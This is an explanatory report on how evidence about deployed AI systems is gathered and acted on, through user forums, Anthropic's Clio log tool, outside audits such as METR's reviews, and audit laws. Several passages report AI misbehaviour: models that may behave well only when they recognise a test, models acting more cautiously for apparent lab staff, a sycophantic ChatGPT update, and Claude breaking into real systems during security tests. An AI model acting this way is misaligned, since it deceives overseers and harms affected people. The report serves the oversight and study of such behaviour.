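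Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% to 3.0% over the same period, and posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. For both, the fitted line turned upwards on 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. The line could bend only at 12 release dates, so the rise may not have begun on that exact day. OpenAI had also added a memory feature to ChatGPT in April 2024, and Dai, Garcia and colleagues do not claim that GPT-4o caused the rise.

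Of 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about companionship, only 364 were about both. People who wrote about companionship were more likely to complain that the model had recently got worse, while people who wrote about therapy were more likely to mention privacy. A form with a single category for "emotional use" would have hidden this difference.

### Detecting the rise as it happened

Dai, Garcia and colleagues then asked how early someone could have noticed. Their monitor, PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation), runs two kinds of betting test on each day's posts. The first checks whether the current features still describe new posts well. If the error in rebuilding the embeddings has risen by more than 5%, PuLSE learns new features from all the posts so far. The second checks whether a feature the analyst chose to follow has become over 5% more common.

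The researchers ran PuLSE on the old posts in order, starting with features from the first 16 weeks and accepting a 10% risk of false alarms. It learned new features three times, in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025. Using the features from April 2024, it raised an alarm about therapy on 29 October 2024, almost six months before the update that OpenAI had to roll back.

The alarm depended on having good features. The first set, from March 2023, already had a therapy feature, but tests on it never raised an alarm, probably because it did not match how people later wrote about therapy. In the September 2023 set, the closest feature, medical and psychological advice, raised an alarm later. Another feature in that set, gratitude towards ChatGPT, would have raised an alarm at about the same time as therapy, but an analyst might have seen no reason to investigate it. Correcting for many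 simultaneous tests usually delayed the alarm by only a few weeks.

The researchers had hindsight, as in the vaccine trial. They selected the therapy features by hand in 2026, when everyone knew that emotional use had become important. An analyst in 2024 would have seen dozens of features, many of them growing by more than 5%. Posts about error messages, lost conversations and slow replies became more common over the three years. Alarms about these would also have been correct, so the analyst would have had to pick out therapy from among them.

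The alarm would also not have shown whether this use was harmful. A fifth of the posts about therapy but not companionship included a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. An analyst who read them in October 2024 might reasonably have concluded that the product was helping people. The topic was also already public. *The Washington Post* had published an article about AI therapy four days before the date of the alarm, and OpenAI had discussed emotional reliance in a document about GPT-4o that August. The alarm would have added evidence that this use was growing, which could have justified a closer study of its effects.

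Reddit's users don't represent ChatGPT's users well, because they are more likely to be young, male, white and educated. *SocialPulse* (2026) warns that studies of online posts often over-represent very active users, but that was less of a problem here than at the hospital. The average person in the data posted 1.5 times, only 32 people posted more than 50 times, and about half of each day's posts came from people who had not posted there before.

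The researchers' filters may matter more. They left out posts with fewer than two comments to remove spam, and they gave popular posts more weight when learning the features. These choices make sense for a study of what forum users cared about, but the comment threshold would exclude a post that describes a strange new fault and gets no reply. A monitor for rare harms would need to keep such posts.

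### What companies find in their logs

Companies can study conversations that nobody complained about. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to do this without staff reading the conversations. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done. The tool embeds the answers and groups them with k-means. Claude then names and summarizes each cluster and arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that staff can browse. The tool protects privacy by instructing Claude to leave out personal details, dropping clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and having a model check the summaries. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

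Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier than invented ones, so Clio may be less accurate on them.

With Clio, Anthropic found problems that no user would have reported. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they showed a coordinated operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Clio also revealed that the company's safety filters often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful. In October 2024, when Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, staff used Clio to look for misuse they had not anticipated.

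Clio is unsuitable for finding rare events because a single conversation, such as one in which Claude gave someone lethal advice, would fall below the minimum cluster size. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum and allows a few authorised staff to trace results to accounts, which gives up some of the privacy protection. Other companies face the same trade-off. Microsoft's study of Bing Copilot conversations, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), reports only figures that combine more than 200 users, so it could not report separately on a fault that affected 150 people. Google's *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026) uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the published results. Clio offers no such guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how an attacker might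 extract private information from its summaries.

Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights and has begun to let outsiders use it. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR. Each group wrote its own questions and received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026, but never saw the conversations. The Stanford group found that in more than half of them, people handed over work that affects others or is hard to undo. Early results from Oxford suggest that users were more positive when Claude was warm, and that they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

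The researchers could not check Claude's answers against the conversations, so a badly worded question was hard to detect. They first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use, and some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic removed the results of one Oxford question because it suspected the wording had distorted them.

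Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains how such distortions arise. If a question asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault in every one, however small. The instructions for naming clusters also favour clear descriptions of harm, so ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". About 10% of conversations cover several topics, but each conversation goes into only one cluster. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring how common something is with fixed categories, including a "nothing notable" option, and using the clusters to understand what each category contains. It also notes that the 2024 accuracy tests covered only topics. Claude's judgements about users' feelings, on which the Oxford study relies, had no such test.

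### Logs and reports compared

| | Usage logs | Individual reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who is included | Any user in the sample, including those who noticed nothing wrong | People who noticed a problem and chose to report it |
| Who can study them | The company and anyone it admits | Anyone, if the reports are public |
| Rare problems | May fall below the minimum cluster size | One detailed report can be enough |
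| What happened afterwards | Usually unknown | The reporter can describe it |
| Rates | Possible, if the labels are accurate | Need outside evidence about users and willingness to report |

Logs are complete in principle, but outside researchers see only part of them. The three outside studies of Claude excluded business customers, and METR's sample included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic also decides who may ask questions and which results to withhold, although it removed or altered less than 5% of the clusters in each study.

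Logs and reports are most useful together. If a resident reports that the city's chatbot gave the wrong deadline, staff could search the logs for every answer about that deadline, count the mistakes and write to the other people affected.

Surveys can fill part of the gap by revealing what conversations alone cannot. Anthropic now samples conversations every day and has linked a survey of users to their usage data. According to its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), people who used Claude in the most automated way expected AI to take over more of their tasks within a year, yet were the most optimistic about what that would mean for their jobs.

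### Frequency and importance

Even a complete log can be a poor guide to which problems matter. A September 2025 paper by OpenAI's economics team found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes self-expression as a niche activity. If auditors chose what to test by number of messages, emotional use would be a low priority.

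In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found colder. Dai, Garcia and colleagues counted 1,332 posts complaining about the change on the ChatGPT forum between 7 and 14 August. At least 406 of them (30.5%) involved emotional engagement, such as grief over the loss of a companion.

The first percentage covers messages from consumers in general, while the second covers complaints from Reddit users just after OpenAI had taken away a model that some of them were attached to. Dividing one by the other therefore wouldn't show how much message counts understate the importance of emotional use. Both percentages can still be accurate, because a use that accounts for few messages can matter a great deal to the people involved. A company that looked only at message counts would have had little warning of their reaction.

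The 1.9% is also a share of messages, not users, so it could come from nearly everyone having an occasional personal conversation, or from a small group whose conversations are almost all personal and who would be at much greater risk of dependence.

Neither the messages nor the posts show whether emotional use helps or harms people. Finding out requires following users over time or running experiments, as the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI did in a joint series of studies on emotional use. They found that both the model's behaviour and the user's can affect the user's wellbeing.

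The hospital's comments raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. There were 72 about medication and 61 about wording and references to patients, so a chart of the clusters would show two problems of similar size. One wrong dose can injure a patient, while most awkward sentences do no harm. Someone with clinical knowledge would have to read the comments and judge how serious each one was before deciding which problem to fix first.

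## Who gathers and judges the evidence

A doctor's comment about a wrong dose in an AI-written note could go to the hospital, the company that makes the software, or a researcher studying several hospitals. The hospital can warn its doctors the same day but cannot change the software. The company can change the software but may never learn whether a patient took the wrong dose. The researcher can publish the problem but must rely on others to fix it. Each also has different reasons to look for the problem or to avoid finding it.

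### Developers, customers and outsiders

| | Developer | Customer | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can see | Usage logs, training records, internal tests | Its own use of the system and what happened afterwards | Public behaviour, volunteers' reports, whatever the company agrees to share |
| Can change | The system | Settings, guidance to staff, choice of supplier | Nothing directly |
| Gains by finding a problem | A better product, fewer lawsuits later | A safer service, grounds to demand a repair | Reputation, evidence for a campaign or court case |
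| Gains by missing it | An earlier release, no bad publicity | No need to admit that it bought badly | Continued access, if the company controls it |

Developers can search for problems on a larger scale than anyone else. In 2026 Anthropic looked for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. The scan relied on an AI agent's search and missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across that set in August while assembling material for the evaluation organisation METR, and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

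Any outsider would have needed Anthropic's help to run that search. But Anthropic noticed the gap in its first scan while preparing for an outside review, which suggests that having to show evidence to others can improve a company's own work.

Customers often have the best view of the consequences, but each sees only its own cases. If 20 hospitals each find three notes with the wrong drug, each may miss a pattern that would be plain from all 60 notes. Customers such as lenders and employers can also be legally responsible for what the system does, so they may prefer not to hold a document that proves discrimination.

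Outsiders can compare companies that would never show each other their records. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. But outsiders also have biases. Campaign groups need findings to campaign on, and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds a disparity than one that doesn't.

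### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". METR published a review of the misalignment section in October. Nobody can calculate a rate for catastrophes that have not happened, so both organisations had to reason from indirect evidence of very different kinds.

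The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. The first is that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. Others are that known misalignment will do little harm, that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage if it existed.

The claim about unnoticed misalignment rests on four kinds of evidence. Anthropic judges that experience with earlier models and tests of the current models make such misalignment "unlikely". It judges that experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour and an examination of how it trained the current models make it "somewhat unlikely". It concludes that all four together make it "very unlikely".

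This step is reasonable if the four kinds of evidence would fail for different reasons. Suppose each has a 30% chance of missing a badly misaligned model. If the misses are independent, all four will miss it 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). But if a single cause could make all four miss it, such as a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the figure could be close to 30%. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

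In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" and say it is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could assess the reasoning and the evidence Anthropic had chosen to include, but could not search the underlying records for evidence it had left out. METR had more evidence for its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff.

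Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited. They rejected much of Anthropic's argument for the rating. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A more capable later model could raise the risk even if Anthropic's training and monitoring stayed the same.

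Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of the report. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have had too much confidence in the monitoring and no way of knowing it.

An outside reviewer can also use evidence that the company did not supply. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of staff who used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because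 no public reports had appeared of Opus 4.6 automating a key field of research. The lack of public reports is weaker evidence than the tests, since a company that had automated its research might not disclose it.

### Choosing, paying and dismissing an auditor

*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, an article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, compares AI auditors to accounting firms. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after Enron's fraud came out. The threat of ruin is supposed to keep auditors honest, but it did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts. Enron had paid the firm about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit.

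The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Under that system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59% did. For a random half of the plants in the trial, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several rules together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

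Anthropic chooses its own evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that it had begun giving METR's staff access similar to its own employees' and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It wrote that evaluators should have no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's role is hard to reconcile with that rule, because it has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since 2025.

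METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic therefore had no fee to withhold, but it could still withdraw the access METR needs to do its assessments. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure of ties that might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and its office is in a research centre that hosts some of them.

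METR's October review criticised most of Anthropic's argument, which is some evidence that METR doesn't simply approve what the company writes. But a reviewer can criticise the reasoning and still judge the conclusion generously, and nobody can tell what a reviewer with fewer ties to Anthropic would have concluded from the same document.

Placing auditors inside a company may make this harder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the idea in September as a way to verify that companies were slowing down. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) quotes two critics of the proposal. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, made a similar point about auditors who go for Friday drinks with the staff. But Chiodo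 also said that auditors mainly need access to people, because someone with a million documents and nobody to ask will get nothing done. Auditors could hardly get that access without risking capture. Rotating them between companies would help, but would lose what each had learned.

Models may also treat insiders differently. In research Krywko describes, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, but an auditor with an employee's account might see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

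### What an auditor may publish

An auditor who sees a lot but can publish little of it is useful mainly to the company. METR did three pieces of work on Anthropic in autumn 2026 under different terms. The last, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

| Work | What METR had | Anthropic's control over the text |
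|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but redacted nothing |
| Research acceleration, November | Results for unreleased models, training metrics, conversations with researchers | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

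METR had much better access in the second review than in the first, but its readers saw much less of the evidence it relied on. METR kept the right to state its main conclusions, to disclose that Anthropic had removed something, and to say whether a finding depended on the removed material. Amodei has said that Anthropic could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Edwards still expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question".

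*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the assessment, gives the results in more detail. Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. METR's main estimate from benchmarks was 1.9 times as fast, but other plausible assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The team also relied on non-public evidence, so readers can't check how it should have narrowed the range.

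Private access let METR correct an impression left by Anthropic's public report, which said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

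Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of an OpenAI agent's attack on the AI company Hugging Face. If evaluators issue only a verdict, outsiders cannot tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly. Published evidence also lets rival companies copy safety methods that work. Anthropic objects that the same details could show other laboratories how to go faster, an argument its co-founder Sam McCandlish made in defence of the November redactions.

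One partial solution is to let a second party read the redacted text. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw an unredacted report, including five passages that Anthropic left out of the public version. A reviewer with this access can tell readers whether the missing text changes the conclusion. When the redactions are in the evaluator's own work, as in November, someone else would have to check them.

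### How outside projects end

Outsiders who collect evidence without a company's agreement avoid these terms, but their projects tend to be fragile. Armin Samii, a software engineer who had delivered for Uber Eats, wrote a browser extension called UberCheats that compared the distance Uber paid a courier for with the actual length of the route. Google removed the extension from the Chrome store in early 2021 after Uber complained about the use of its name, which Uber could do without showing that the calculations were wrong.

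Driver's Seat was a cooperative owned by drivers. Its app collected data on their trips and earnings, showed them how much they actually made per hour, and combined the data for sale to public agencies. The cooperative was better organised than one engineer's extension and had a source of income, but it also closed. A project like this has to find money every year and repair its software whenever a platform changes its app, so the platform can outlast it by waiting. FairFare has a similar weakness, because it can collect trip data only as long as Argyle can retrieve it from Uber.

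Such a project can end before it has collected enough reports to detect a problem. In the mortgage simulation, a nonprofit with 20 reports a week would have needed more than two and a half years to detect some disparities, which is longer than most volunteer projects last.

Researchers also face legal risks. In 2016 Christian Sandvig, whose team had proposed auditing platforms with false accounts, joined other researchers in suing the US government over a computer crime law that they feared made it a crime to break a website's terms of service. A federal judge ruled in 2020 that breaking such terms alone was not a crime under it, but a company can still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to promise not to sue or suspend people who test their systems in good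 faith. Unlike a law, such a promise protects researchers only from the companies that make it.

### New York City's hiring law

Laws can also require a company to have an audit. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers tools that make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions. An employer that uses such a tool must get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates. The auditor may not have helped to build or use the tool and may not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, and the city does not accredit auditors.

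For a tool that selects candidates, the audit reports an impact ratio for each group by sex and by race or ethnicity:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40% of white applicants, the highest rate of any group, and 30% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has complied, but it has also given evidence to anyone who wants to sue under discrimination law. An employer whose lawyers see an unfavourable draft may therefore prefer not to publish it.

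For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). Many of the others may have complied, because the law covers only tools that weigh heavily in the decision, and employers decide whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is breaking the law. The term "null compliance" refers to this uncertainty.

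The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department.

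Better call handling would probably not have produced many more complaints. A rejected applicant rarely knows that software was involved, let alone that the employer should have published an audit. A department that waits for complaints about this law will receive few, even if employers widely ignore it. The comptroller found the 17 cases by checking companies nobody had complained about.

### Audits and data access in the European Union

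The EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines, including their recommendation algorithms. Any platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The rules on independence are stricter than New York's. An auditor may not have sold related services to the platform in the previous 12 months, may not sell it any in the following 12, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The fee may not depend on the result. A platform can remove confidential material from the public report, but the European Commission receives the full version.

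Platforms published the first reports in late 2024. The Commission designates the platforms, so outsiders knew which companies had to produce a report, unlike in New York. The audits also went well beyond a single ratio, covering duties on moderation, advertising and the protection of minors. Some auditors declined to reach conclusions on matters that the Commission was already investigating, often those of most public interest.

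Many of the duties also have no precise standard. Platforms must reduce risks to society with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". An auditor can verify that a platform has an appeals process far more easily than it can verify that the platform's algorithm poses an acceptable risk to elections.

The Act also lets researchers gather evidence independently of the auditor. Platforms must let eligible researchers study data that is already public. Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply to a national regulator for access to internal data. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, and study a systemic risk in the EU. The platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets, but the regulator decides. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches,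 including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

This arrangement gives the company less control over which questions are asked, because researchers can ask about things outside the list of legal duties that auditors work through. But it is slower, and researchers cannot use it to study an AI product that is not part of a designated platform.

### Laws and pledges in late 2026

Several US states have begun to require or regulate audits of frontier models, which are the most advanced general-purpose systems. According to the Transparency Coalition, which advised legislators on some of these measures, three states passed laws in 2026:

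- Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit each year, and sets rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results.
- California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone who is not on it from selling AI audits.
- Virginia's HB 797 tells a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors.

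A register identifies auditors and lets the state exclude dishonest ones. It shows that they are competent only if they must pass a test to join, and that test requires an agreed method of auditing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend and that people disagree about which risks matter most. Illinois has required audits before the field has agreed on how to do them, while California has started with the standards.

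The main federal commitment is a voluntary accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the White House in September 2026. The accord set no dates for its four commitments, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed deadlines in December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

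The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with one. The deadlines also come in an awkward order, since a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor would presumably check. Each company writes those standards and chooses its auditor. An audit on these terms could still reveal a great deal.

Congress could replace much of the state legislation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with legislators. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law in favour of federal rules, and Mowshowitz was not convinced that it was better than passing nothing. A national standard would spare companies several different audits, but a weak one would also prevent states such as Illinois from requiring more.

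### Private auditors, public inspectors or both

Private auditors can recruit specialists at salaries that governments struggle to match, and they can start work without waiting for legislation, which is an advantage when models change every few months. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, since nobody else will be able to examine the work done in that role. But as Gujarat illustrates, if companies choose and pay their auditors, those who find fewer problems may get more business, and honest auditors will lose out even if nobody takes a bribe.

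A company can't dismiss a public inspector, and the law can require the company to hand over records and punish it for lying. Amodei cited bank supervisors, some of whom work inside banks, as a precedent for embedded evaluators. But supervisors have legal powers over the bank, while METR has only the powers Anthropic agrees to give it. Public inspection can also fail. New York's department found one problem where the comptroller found 17. Inspectors may lack expertise or staff, and a government that wants its AI industry to succeed may not want them to be thorough.

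In a mixed system, private auditors would do the technical work, while a public body would license them, assign them to companies, pay them from a levy on the industry and repeat some of their tests. A similar system worked in Gujarat, and this one would suit hiring tools and loan decisions well. Anyone with the records can recalculate an impact ratio, so an auditor who reported a false one would run a serious risk of being caught.

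This approach would be harder to apply to the question METR faced in October. An engineer can measure the smoke from a chimney again, but if a second team examined Anthropic's argument about misalignment and disagreed with the first, no measurement could show which team was right. Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors, and for frontier models there may be only a handful. Cotra doubts that "auditing" is yet the right aim for these risks, because companies' claims about them are too vague to verify. She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish what they find.

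A public body could still help with such questions by reading the unredacted evidence and by requiring companies to give investigators access, so that a company could not end an investigation it disliked. The public body could also give the same material to two teams working separately. Any disagreement would show how much a verdict such as "low" depends on who is judging, though not immediately which team was right.

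## What institutions do with the results

Suppose residents' reports and a check of the logs both show that a city's housing benefit chatbot gives out wrong payment dates. Staff still have to decide how urgent the problem is, find the cause, correct it and tell the people the chatbot misled. If the supplier knew about the fault and hid it, a court or regulator may also have to impose a penalty. Even when the finding is sound, the process can stop at any of these steps, often because the people with the evidence cannot take the next one.

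### From a finding to a remedy

Institutions first triage the reports, sorting them by how serious and urgent they are. A single complaint about a Friday deadline comes before forty complaints about a confusing button, which can wait a week.

Investigators then try to reproduce the wrong answer and work out which part of the system produced it. If the chatbot copied an old date from the council's website, the council can correct the page the same day. If the model invented the date, the supplier may have to change the model's instructions, and should then rerun earlier test questions to check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

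Correcting a system helps only its future users. A resident who missed a payment last month because of an error needs to be told and may have a claim for compensation. Few companies will notify such people unprompted, because a letter admitting a mistake can become evidence in a lawsuit. Sanctions usually have to come from a different party. The city can withhold money from its supplier if the contract allows it, but only a regulator or court can impose a fine.

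### Fixing the trigger in advance

A trigger is a result, chosen beforehand, that obliges or prompts the administrator to act. The city might decide that if a sequential test flags any group of residents, the head of the benefit office must have 100 of that group's conversations checked within ten working days and publish the outcome. The city would also need a trigger for single events, such as an eviction that followed a wrong answer, because it should not wait for more evictions before acting.

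If staff decide how many reports are too many only after seeing them, they can always find a reason to set the limit just above the current number. After the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025, OpenAI committed to blocking releases because of warnings from expert testers, even when A/B test results look good.

The right level for a trigger depends on what acting would cost and what it would prevent. Acting is worthwhile if

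chance that the problem is real × harm that acting would prevent > cost of acting

Suppose wrong payment dates would cost residents $20,000 over the next month. Checking 100 conversations costs $500, so if the check would reveal the fault in time, it is worth doing even at a 3% chance that the fault is real. Switching off the chatbot for the month would cost $12,000 in extra telephone staff, which makes sense only if the chance is above 60%. The city should therefore set several triggers, with a cheap check requiring much weaker evidence than a shutdown.

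False alarms also do less obvious harm. People who have seen several may ignore the next warning, and a mistaken alarm about a vaccine can leave children unprotected against a disease. But the administrator usually bears the consequences of a false alarm, while users bear those of a missed fault, so an administrator who sets the trigger alone has a reason to set it too high.

Vague wording can make a trigger useless. When the US road safety regulator was unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that there were defects or said that the defects had nothing to do with safety (Wei and Heim, 2026, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). One later recalled its vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption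 even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%.

### Vaccine reports and consumer complaints

US health agencies search VAERS, the national vaccine reporting system, for an unusual number of reports linking one vaccine to one side effect. A single report shows only that someone fell ill after a vaccination, which would sometimes have happened anyway. If the number of reports is well above what the normal rate of the illness would produce, the agencies commission studies using other data. One source is the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of health care organisations whose medical records include people who never reported anything, so researchers can calculate actual rates of illness.

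In 1999 the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in infants who had been given a new rotavirus vaccine. The reports could not prove that the vaccine was the cause, but they justified an investigation, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended suspending the vaccine in the meantime. Researchers' studies supported the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the product that October.

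The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) passes individual complaints on to companies, which normally have 15 days to respond, or up to 60 if they need more time. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), it received 6.6 million complaints in 2025 and sent 90% of them to companies, which answered 99.6% of those on time. Companies closed 37% with non-monetary relief, such as a corrected record, 53% with an explanation alone, and fewer than 1% with money. People who complain to the CFPB can expect more for themselves than most people who report to VAERS, but a company can correct one customer's record without looking for the cause of the error.

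Companies also influence which complaints the public can see. In 2025 they returned about 469,800 complaints because they suspected fraud by the consumer, and one credit reporting agency returned more than 90% of them. The CFPB leaves such complaints out of its public database, so outsiders cannot check whether they were fraudulent. Many may well have been, given the large number of copied and automated complaints that year.

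Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement action or legislation that had resulted from patterns in the complaint database. The CFPB describes complaints as an important source for its work. Its archived page *How we use complaint data* lists supervision, enforcement and rule-making among the uses, and *The Bureau's enforcement work* says complaints are among the sources that may lead the bureau to open an investigation. Neither statement shows that a particular pattern led to a particular case. The consultancy Ankura's *Analyzing 10 Years of CFPB Enforcement Activity* found that credit reporting accounted for more than half of nearly four million complaints but only 2% of the bureau's litigation, and concluded that the number of complaints was not the main influence on enforcement.

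The bureau may have good reasons for this. Credit repair firms send complaints in bulk, and a practice that annoys many people may be legal. Complaints may also have prompted cases in smaller markets without anyone recording the connection. It seems that complaints help the bureau choose what to investigate, but that no public rule requires it to investigate a given pattern. Academic researchers have found troubling trends in the same data, so the lack of such a rule is a choice about how to use the database.

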